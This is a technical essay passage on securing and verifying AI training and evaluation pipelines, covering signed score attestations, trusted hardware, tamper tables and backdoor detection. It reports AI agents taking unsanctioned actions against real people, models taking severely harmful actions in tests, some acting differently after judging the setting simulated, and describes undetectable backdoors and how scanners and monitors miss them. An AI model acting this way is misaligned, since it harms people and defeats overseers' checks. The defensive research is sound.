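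An evaluation with live internet access can only be a logged stage, like the training run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gives models internet access to see what they can do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, although it thinks full testing needs that access.

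### Binding a score to a file

A score of 71% is hard to interpret without the exact conditions. The attestation should contain the digests of Q, the questions, the harness and any grader. It should also list the temperature, random seed, maximum answer length, chat template, number of attempts per question, serving software and hardware. A digest of the complete answers lets a second party check the scoring without running the model again.

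These details prevent a developer from testing one file and releasing another unnoticed. If the team tests W and ships Q, the digest in the attestation won't match the file that users have. The difference between W and Q matters even when nobody cheats, because conversion can damage a model, and some weights produce bad outputs only after quantization. A user of a remote model has no file to compare, so the provider or trusted hardware has to confirm the match.

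A correctly bound score can still be selected from many. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Singh and colleagues that one frontier laboratory tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best. Picking the best of several runs of a single model gives a smaller advantage. If chance moves the score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs will be about 3.7 points above the average. Deterministic inference removes this advantage only if the team also fixes the seed and the wording of the prompts, since changing either gives the team another score to choose from.

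An append-only log can expose the selection if each run gets an entry before it starts. A run without a published result would then be visible, and the developer would have to explain it. Logging only finished runs is not enough, because whoever controls the machine can stop a run that is going badly and leave no entry.

Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leakage in about half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that the resulting score inflation grows with model size. The hybrid helps because an auditor can search the frozen dataset D for the questions, although a simple search misses paraphrases and translations. It is safer to write the questions after the team has signed R and to publish a digest of the questions. The pre-training text can't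 contain questions that nobody had written, although later fine-tuning data still could.

Keeping a test private prevents accidental leaks only until its first use on a closed model. The developer's servers receive the questions in readable form, and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to store them. The developer is unlikely to hand over the weights.

### Tests inside trusted hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how trusted hardware can protect both the developer's model and the auditor's test. Each party first checks the hardware's signed measurement of the software. The developer then sends encrypted weights to the protected machine, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and test code. The machine runs the test in a sandbox, releases one overall result, and signs it together with digests of the model, the test code and the questions.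 The attestation goes into a public log.

Two more parts of the design fit the hybrid. A protected machine can quantize the model and attest which full-precision weights the smaller file came from. Later, a protected server can refuse to load any model whose digest differs from the one in the audit, and send users a signed statement linking each answer to the audit result. The server would thus make the comparison for users of a remote model, who can't make it themselves.

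Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the quantized file and deploy the full-precision model, treating the audit as a valid approximation. This use is less safe. The approximation may be reasonable for an ordinary model, but not if someone has prepared the weights to behave differently at the two precisions.

They tested a prototype with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time ran the model only on CPUs. Each of the three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarization and toxic answers, used 500 prompts. The table gives the speed, cost and results for two of the tests.

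| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Correct on knowledge test | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, the enclave cost 48 times as much as a GPU. The overhead they report, 21.7 times, is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the enclave's speed, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours, compared with 17 minutes on the GPU. The three 4-bit runs should have scored the same, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random sampling. The hardware can therefore sign an accurate record of a score that could differ by several points if the evaluation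 were repeated.

Protected GPUs have since removed most of this overhead. Asad and Grunseid measured inference as well as training. With protection, a 229-billion-parameter model ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. On a single GPU, the slowdown was under 1% with well-tuned software and 35% to 39% with an unmodified version of SGLang. Protection adds at least 12 microseconds to each instruction the main processor sends to the GPU, and the well-tuned software sends a whole sequence of instructions at once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, similarly reports less than 7% overhead for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model.

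Asad and Grunseid also warn that some GPU timers are unreliable in protected mode. Software that chooses between calculation methods by timing them may therefore choose badly, or differently from one run to the next. An evaluator who wants repeatable answers should fix those choices in advance.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they call the first test of a proprietary frontier-class model on another organisation's private questions that kept both the model and the questions secret. Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from a reserve set of the AILuminate safety test, run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. The test ran on a protected NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. A second test used questions from Singapore's AI safety institute.

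The two sides also had to keep some of their code secret. Their system lets each side hide code that calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Both sides must approve the visible code before anything runs.

The trial did not fully meet this standard. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have taken too much work, so the evaluators accepted some code they could not inspect. Nobody outside Google can reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, because their inputs include Google's private signing keys. A Google service also verified the hardware's attestation, so Google was the model's owner, the cloud provider and the verifier, even though the purpose was to hide the questions from Google. The evaluators still had more protection than an ordinary connection to Google's servers would have given them.

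Trask and colleagues report no test scores or speed measurements, so the trial shows that the arrangement can work, but not how well. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, decrypted the answers and judged them. The hardware could be used to verify how Gemini produced the answers, but the judgements still depended on people. Trask and colleagues found that the main delays came from legal agreements and code review.

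### What good tests can make up for

Trustworthy tests can make up for much of what a training log leaves uncertain. They measure the model's behaviour regardless of its cause, so they can find damage from bad data, a coding error or a faulty conversion, even when every record is accurate. If the weights are open, anyone can run the tests without trusting the developer.

Evaluation tests are good at finding broad damage. On 2,000 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 1 point, so a fall to 65% is very unlikely to be chance. Swapping in a different model or a much earlier checkpoint will usually change the score by more than 5 points. Checking a digest detects a swap with less computation if someone knows the correct digest. Tests help when the untrusted step is training itself and no correct digest exists.

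A drop in the score has to be measured against what an honest run would have scored, and nobody knows that exactly. Earlier checkpoints and similar models give an estimate, but sabotage that lowered the score by 2 points could be mistaken for an unlucky choice of settings.

Behaviour tied to a rare trigger is a much bigger problem. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possibilities. A billion random prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cover about 10^12 of them, or 0.1%. Ordinary questions may also miss the trigger, since an attacker can pick a sequence that never occurs in normal text. This is why the backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained looked normal on standard capability tests.

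Testers can also miss common behaviour if they never create the situation that triggers it. Anthropic acknowledged in its September report that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents. The company had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Nobody had planted this behaviour or tried to hide it, whereas an attacker could deliberately choose a far less likely situation as the trigger.

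Strict isolation makes a test safer and easier to repeat, but it can also make the test less like ordinary use, which may affect the result. In Anthropic's reconstruction, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The company is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world and considers representative tests of this kind an open research problem.

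### A theoretical limit

Cryptography limits what testers can find by querying a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a client who hires a dishonest contractor to train a classifier. The contractor adds a component that checks whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the contractor wants. On every other input, it gives the same output as the honestly trained model.

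To find an input on which the backdoored model and the clean one differ, a tester would have to forge a digital signature without the private key. If secure digital signatures exist, as cryptographers generally assume, no feasible number of queries will reveal the backdoor, even to a tester who has a perfect copy of the clean model for comparison.

The proof assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who examined the network could notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from a tester with the full weights, but only for simple kinds of network and under further assumptions about hard mathematical problems. In one of these constructions, the contractor trains on the correct data with the correct method and tampers only with the random numbers. Inspecting the finished model would not reveal this tampering, but a record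 of the run should prevent it if the random numbers come from a public seed that the trainer can't choose.

The result does not guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable if the attacker only adds poisoned examples to the training data. The model may retain traces of those examples.

### Searching for planted behaviour

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses such traces in a scanner for backdoored models, which tend to memorise some of their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts a model to reveal memorised text, then looks for fragments that cause unusual patterns in the model's attention and output. It requires access to the weights, but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Among models trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, it detected 36 of 41 (88%), and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

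Those are good results for a method with so little prior information, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal on a public hub, where most models are presumably clean. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about ten false alarms for every backdoor it found. The method works best when the trigger produces one fixed output, because a backdoor that makes an agent behave differently in each situation leaves a less regular pattern.

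People with more access can look for less specific problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. Because all four examined the same model, the exercise could not measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model without one. It also did not test behaviour that depends on a secret trigger.

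This favours the hybrid over tests alone, because a frozen dataset, signed checkpoints and a log give investigators something to search besides the finished model. But if the log omits the poisoned data, they may search the wrong records.

Monitoring after release offers another chance to catch a backdoor, because an attacker eventually has to use the trigger. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The publisher of downloadable weights also can't ensure that anyone runs monitors.

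On present evidence, good evaluation can make up for an unverified training run if the concern is broad damage or an honest mistake, but not if it is an insider who planted a backdoor trigger. Published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers made themselves, mostly without trying to evade the detector being tested, so a determined attacker would probably evade detection more often.

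In a fair test, the attackers would know the detection methods and have time to work around them. The test could use the models from the proposed blind trial of training logs. One group of auditors could only question the models, a second would also get the weights, and a third would get all of that plus the data, checkpoints and logs. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% would take 59 clean models with no false alarms. Most of these could be fine-tuned copies, which are inexpensive to make.

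If the second group found nearly all the backdoors, a company could reasonably use open models from runs it can't verify. If only the third group succeeded, the evaluation would require the training records, so gaps in the log would weaken the evaluation as well as the records. If all three groups failed, the only remaining protection against a planted trigger would be controlling or replaying the run.

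## Where the trust boundary falls

Tests cannot yet replace trust in the people who control a training run, so anyone who relies on the finished model needs to know who those people are. The trust boundary separates the people and systems that could alter the model unnoticed from those that could not. Each stage of the pipeline has its own boundary, but the user needs to know the boundary for the whole pipeline.

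### What a Build Level covers

SLSA levels are not transitive, in the sense that SLSA rates each build separately and has no single level for an artifact together with everything that went into it. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* says that people are expected to combine the separate ratings into a picture of a whole supply chain, though a count is the closest thing the standard has to a method for doing so.

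The count appears in a verification summary, a signed statement by someone who has checked an artifact on behalf of others. One field gives the artifact's level, and an optional field gives the number of dependencies at each level, including indirect ones. A verifier who leaves out the optional field makes no claim about the dependencies.

Suppose a verifier checks the reference pipeline and finds D, W and Q at Level 3, the chosen checkpoint K at Level 2 and the web snapshot R at Level 0. The jobs also used 40 software packages, all at Level 3. The summary for Q can accurately give Level 3 and omit the rest. If the verifier includes the dependencies, the summary lists 42 at Level 3, one at Level 2 and one at Level 0. These counts don't show that the Level 2 item is the source of every weight in the model rather than a minor script. The converted file can therefore be at Level 3 even though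 a log is the only evidence of the model's origin.

A level also assumes trust in a platform, which SLSA defines to include hardware, people and organisations as well as software. Level 3 does not protect against a malicious insider who runs the platform. Each verifier must decide which platforms to trust and how far. In the standard's sample configuration, the verifier trusts one platform only to Level 2, although the platform claims Level 3.

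SLSA applies its requirements to every system that supplies information for the provenance. In a logged run, the training job usually reports its own step number, its position in the dataset and the batches it used. Even if a well-protected control plane signs those reports, the training machines are still inside the trust boundary, along with everyone who can log in to them.

### Adding up the stages

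Number the stages and handoffs from 1 to *n*. Let *A*ᵢ be the set of people who, acting alone, could alter the result at point *i* without any later check exposing it. The people who could alter the release unnoticed are then

*A* = *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₙ

The sets combine as a union because an attacker needs only one way in. Making a stage hermetic removes people from that stage's set, but anyone who controls the training run stays in *A* however well the team secures everything else.

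For example, suppose 12 data engineers, 40 training engineers, 6 release engineers and 5 administrators could each tamper unnoticed somewhere in the pipeline, and nobody has two roles. *A* then has 63 members. Hermetic data preparation and conversion remove the data and release engineers, which leaves 45. If each person had an independent 0.1% chance per year of turning malicious or losing their credentials to an attacker, the chance of at least one case would fall from 6.1% to 4.4%. Closing the training run to the 40 training engineers instead would lower it to 2.3%, and doing both would lower it to 0.5%. The 0.1% is invented, but the proportions stay roughly the same for any small probability.

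The hybrid therefore removes most of *A* if hundreds of contractors can write to the data storage but only ten people can reach the training machines. If the same 40 engineers prepare the data, train the model and convert it, the hermetic stages remove nobody from *A*, though they leave those engineers fewer ways to act.

If two platforms each build D and someone compares the results, *A*ᵢ becomes the intersection of the two platforms' sets. It is empty only if the platforms are really separate. SLSA warns that if all the rebuilders run the same pipeline software, and a build request can trigger a flaw in it, one attacker can compromise them all. An administrator with accounts on both platforms would also remain in the intersection.

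### Biba's minimum and Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Computer security has two classic answers to whether a strict later stage can make up for a weak earlier one. The dispute over the hybrid pipeline is largely about which answer applies to a training run.

Kenneth Biba's model, from 1977, gives every program and every file an integrity level. In its "low-water mark" version, a program that reads a file of lower integrity drops to that file's level, and from then on it can write only to files at that level or below. The output therefore can't rank higher than the program's starting level or any of the inputs:

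*i*(output) ≤ min(*i*(program), *i*(input 1), *i*(input 2), …)

Biba proved that this carries through any chain of reads and writes, so the last file in a chain never ranks above the first.

If SLSA levels are used as integrity levels, a chain that starts at D gives Q a rating of 2 because the training run is at Level 2, which is the critics' objection to the hybrid. But a chain that starts at R gives Q a rating of 0, and so would a completely locked-down run on the same web text. Taken strictly, Biba's rule lowers the rating of every model trained on unvetted data, so it rates a locked-down run above the hybrid only if the chain starts after data preparation.

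Biba saw that the rule was awkward in practice because levels only go down, so a program can lose access to files it needs until it is restarted. He also described milder versions. One blocks nothing and only tracks how far low-integrity information could have spread. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe its levels as reflecting "contamination". Another lets programs read anything and relies on them to process it correctly.

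In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson built a different model around such trusted processing. They started from commercial bookkeeping, where information of unknown quality arrives constantly. A clerk types in an invoice, and the figure becomes a trusted entry only after a certified procedure has compared it with the order and the delivery note. Only certified procedures may change trusted data, and each one must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. The person who certifies a procedure must not run it. A separate check, such as balancing the books, confirms that the data are still valid. Under these conditions, the output can be more trusted than the input.

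Their paper prompted a workshop in October 1987, documented in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Researchers also kept working on Biba's approach. *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* (Karger, Austel and Toll, 2000) presented a model meant to suit commercial needs better and solve many of the perceived problems with Biba's.

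Conversion fits Clark and Wilson's model well. The converter is a fixed procedure, one person can approve it and another can run it, and if the conversion is reproducible, anyone with W can repeat it to check the result. Data preparation fits only in part. A second builder can confirm that the filters did what their code specifies, but nobody can certify that they removed every harmful document. The procedure therefore doesn't make web text trusted the way the clerk's checks make a typed figure a trusted entry.

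Training doesn't fit the Clark-Wilson model at present. Engineers can change the weights by uncertified means, and an ordinary log holds too little to reconstruct what happened. Most importantly, training has no check like balancing the books, which shows an auditor that something is wrong when debits and credits differ. Weights with a hidden trigger can pass every available test. Biba's minimum better describes the origin of the weights, and the strict conversion that follows cannot raise their integrity level. Exact replay would change this by letting an auditor reconstruct each step and check the result. A reliable test for backdoors would also help, even without a full reconstruction.

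### Who can tamper with what

The table applies the rule to five kinds of tampering with the reference pipeline. "Prevented" means a check stops the change before it affects the release. "Recorded" means the change leaves evidence that the person making it cannot remove, but somebody has to look at that evidence. "Open" means the person has at least one way to make the change without leaving reliable evidence.

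| Who | Altered shards | Undeclared training data | Swapped checkpoint | Altered converted file | False scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with storage access | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Data engineer | Recorded | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Training engineer | Open | Open | Recorded | Prevented | Prevented |
| Platform administrator | Open | Open | Open | Recorded | Open |
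| Whole organisation | Open | Open | Open | Recorded | Open |

These entries depend on several assumptions. The outsider can write to storage but has no signing key and cannot start jobs. An outsider who steals a training engineer's password belongs in the training engineer's row. The data engineer writes the preparation scripts and starts the jobs that run them. The training engineer can log in to the training machines and change the code there, but cannot reach the storage logs, the conversion jobs or the tests. One group of administrators runs all the platforms and can use their signing keys. Every party except the whole organisation acts alone.

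The training job checks each shard as it reads it, restarts only from checkpoints named in the log, and relies on the storage service to compute checkpoint digests. The company publishes W and Q but keeps R and the test questions private, and users check the signature on Q. A false score is a signed score that the declared test did not produce for Q. The table omits harmful text planted on the web before the crawl, because the pipeline would process it as declared.

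The job rejects a shard that changed after signing, but the data engineer can write the same change into a preparation script. The hermetic job then runs the script and lists it among its inputs, so altered shards are marked "Recorded" for the data engineer.

The training engineer's "Recorded" covers only whole checkpoints, which are too large to copy in unnoticed. Someone with a login could also edit a few weights in memory, which would be as hard to notice as extra data. The engineer cannot forge a score, but with access to the test questions could raise a genuine one by secretly training on them.

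Only one column offers any protection against the administrators and the company as a whole. Anyone can convert the published W and compare the result with Q, so even the company cannot hide a mismatch if the conversion is reproducible. But this restricts the company very little, since it could alter W before converting it. SLSA can reduce the risk from insiders in an organisation the user trusts, but it does not claim to address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software.

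"Recorded" is also weaker for a training run than for an ordinary build. An unexpected login in the provenance is reason enough to reject an ordinary build, but training engineers log in too often to reject every run with a login. Somebody therefore has to read each session and judge whether it was harmless. If nobody does, the people with "Recorded" entries belong in *A* too.

### Why the operator's own log is not enough

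A log doesn't constrain an operator who can rewrite it. An operator who holds the signing key and every copy of the log can delete an entry, recompute all the later digests and sign the result again, and a new reader will find a consistent history. SLSA's list of threats includes two related attacks: an administrator disables a protection, makes a change and re-enables the protection, or a hosting company's employee serves a malicious version to one client and the normal version to everyone else. If the operator sends the log's latest digest every hour to several independent organisations that act as witnesses and compare what they receive, the operator can't change anything older than an hour or show different histories to different people without contradicting a digest that a witness holds. For a 90-day run this comes to 2,160 digests of 32 bytes, or 69 kilobytes, and the digests reveal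 nothing about the model. SLSA similarly recommends publishing a digest of each attestation in a third-party log. However, witnesses can't detect that an entry was false or missing from the start.

### The price of two-person approval

Other measures can take people out of *A*, though some are much more burdensome than others. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for estimating these burdens, from two production runs on a cluster of 9,600 GPUs. Engineers restarted training 20 times to change code or data during a three-month run for a model with more than 70 billion parameters. They did so 31 times during a one-month run for a model with more than 200 billion parameters, which activates only some of its weights for each token.

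Requiring a second engineer to approve each of these changes would take little computing time. Even if the whole cluster stood idle for an hour each time, the delays would add up to 0.9% of the longer run and 4.3% of the shorter one. Most of that idle time is avoidable, because ByteDance already holds non-urgent changes until the next hardware failure, with a default limit of 24 hours, and they could be reviewed while training continues. Only urgent fixes, for which ByteDance stops training at once, would leave the cluster idle during review. If five of the 20 changes were urgent and each review took 15 minutes, the delay would use up 12,000 GPU-hours, or $24,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

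Freezing the code on the first day would probably have taken far more hardware time. Both runs started with simple training code, which engineers kept improving. By the end, the code used the hardware 1.25 times as efficiently as at the start in the longer run, and 1.58 times as efficiently in the shorter one. This is a strong argument for approving interventions instead of locking the run down completely.

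When changes require approval, a lone attacker needs either an accomplice or a careless reviewer. In the example with 40 training engineers, the yearly chance that at least one is corrupt or compromised is 3.9%, and the chance that two are is below 0.1%. If reviewers approve one malicious change in 20, the yearly chance that a lone attacker succeeds with a single attempt is about 0.2%, so careless reviews are a bigger risk than collusion. The highest level of SLSA's source-code track requires two trusted people to review every change, but SLSA lists collusion, cleverly disguised code and rubber-stamping as threats it does not address. It suggests that a producer can ask for more reviewers or more senior ones, with diminishing returns. Approval also doesn't stop a dishonest engineer who can log in to the training machines directly.

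### The price of a separate loader and log

A data-loading service run by another team needs little hardware, and the same team could keep the intervention log. ByteDance stores every modification in its own database, so it already has most of what such a log would contain. The main additional expense is staff on call around the clock, since a fault in the loader would stop 9,600 GPUs.

Checkpoints are more of a problem. In the hybrid, a storage service outside the engineers' control signs each one. But Wan and colleagues stopped relying on remote storage for restarts, because it is slow to read from and its failures can hang or crash training. Their system keeps checkpoints on the training machines, with backups on other machines in the cluster. It can save a checkpoint at every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. Those copies never pass through an independent service, and a training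 engineer with a login might be able to change them.

Going back to remote checkpoints would be expensive. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes as a typical interval between checkpoints, at which a restart loses 15 minutes of training on average. The longer run had 175 incidents, counting the planned changes. If each caused such a loss, the total would be 44 hours, or 2% of the run. That is 420,000 GPU-hours, or $840,000 at the same assumed price. The shorter run, with 125 incidents, would lose 4.3%.

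A compromise is to restart from the local copies but keep sending a signed checkpoint to the storage service every half hour. An auditor could then replay the training between two signed checkpoints, including any restart in between. ByteDance's engineers sometimes do a small version of this after a planned change, going back several steps and checking that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. They do this to catch their own mistakes, and a matching loss over a few steps doesn't prove that the weights are identical or that later steps were run honestly. But their practice suggests that exact short replays on the same cluster are practical for at least some production runs, so the team that keeps the log could require one after every restart.

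### The price of trusted hardware

Protecting the whole run with trusted hardware is the most expensive measure. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10% to 13% slowdown on a single machine. For a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, or 20.7 million GPU-hours, that would add 2.1 to 2.7 million GPU-hours, or $4 million to $5 million, not counting any additional slowdown in traffic between machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time needed to start protected machines and verify their attestations, which could matter in a run with 175 restarts.

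Losing profiling tools might set the run back more than encryption does. Wan and colleagues regard continuous tuning, based on profiling the running job, as essential at this scale. The loss would exceed that from encryption if protected GPUs prevented engineers from achieving even a third of the 1.58-fold improvement.

Protecting only parts of the run adds much less overhead. The loader, the log and the service that signs checkpoints run on ordinary processors, so a team can put them in trusted environments without encrypting the traffic between GPUs. An administrator could then secretly change what these services record only by breaking the hardware's protection or getting altered software approved. The training job itself would remain exposed.

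Trusted hardware also brings the chip makers and whoever approves the software that the hardware attests inside the trust boundary. Asad and Grunseid measured only the hardware's speed and assumed it was secure.

Given what each measure requires, a team should start with outside witnesses, then close direct logins and require approval for changes, then separate the loader. With exact replays after restarts, most of the training engineer's "Open" entries would become "Recorded". So would some of the administrator's entries if separate groups of administrators ran the platforms, or if the small services ran in trusted hardware. None of this changes the row for the whole organisation, which can approve its own changes and staff every team. That row improves only when outsiders can recompute something themselves, as they can with the conversion.

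### What a hybrid pipeline may claim

A company that runs the reference pipeline could accurately publish this statement, with a digest for each artifact it names:

> Our build platform used hermetic jobs that meet SLSA Build Level 3 to prepare dataset D from snapshot R and to convert weights W into file Q. W comes from checkpoints of a training run whose provenance meets Build Level 2. The run's log lists D as the only training data and records 20 interventions. We cannot rule out unrecorded data or changes by people with access to the training machines, by platform administrators or by our company as a whole. Q scored S on test E.

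The statement gives the levels separately and mentions hermeticity in addition to them, because no current SLSA level requires it. A company that uses outside witnesses can add their names and how often they receive a digest. Without the sentence about what the company cannot rule out, many readers would assume that the log is complete. In SLSA's summary format, a verifier who has not checked the dependencies should omit the field for them, because an empty field would mean that Q has no dependencies.

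A shorter version would claim too much:

> This model is SLSA Build Level 3.

Only the conversion and data preparation are at that level. Most people would take "this model" to include the training, which is at Level 2.

Another tempting sentence goes wrong in a different way:

> Our signed log proves that we trained this model only on dataset D.

A signed log can still be incomplete. Whether the run used other data depends on the training engineers, the administrators and the company, who all have an "Open" entry in that column. The company may say that the log lists no other data, but it may not say that the run used only the listed data until an independent auditor has replayed the whole run from verified starting weights and obtained W.
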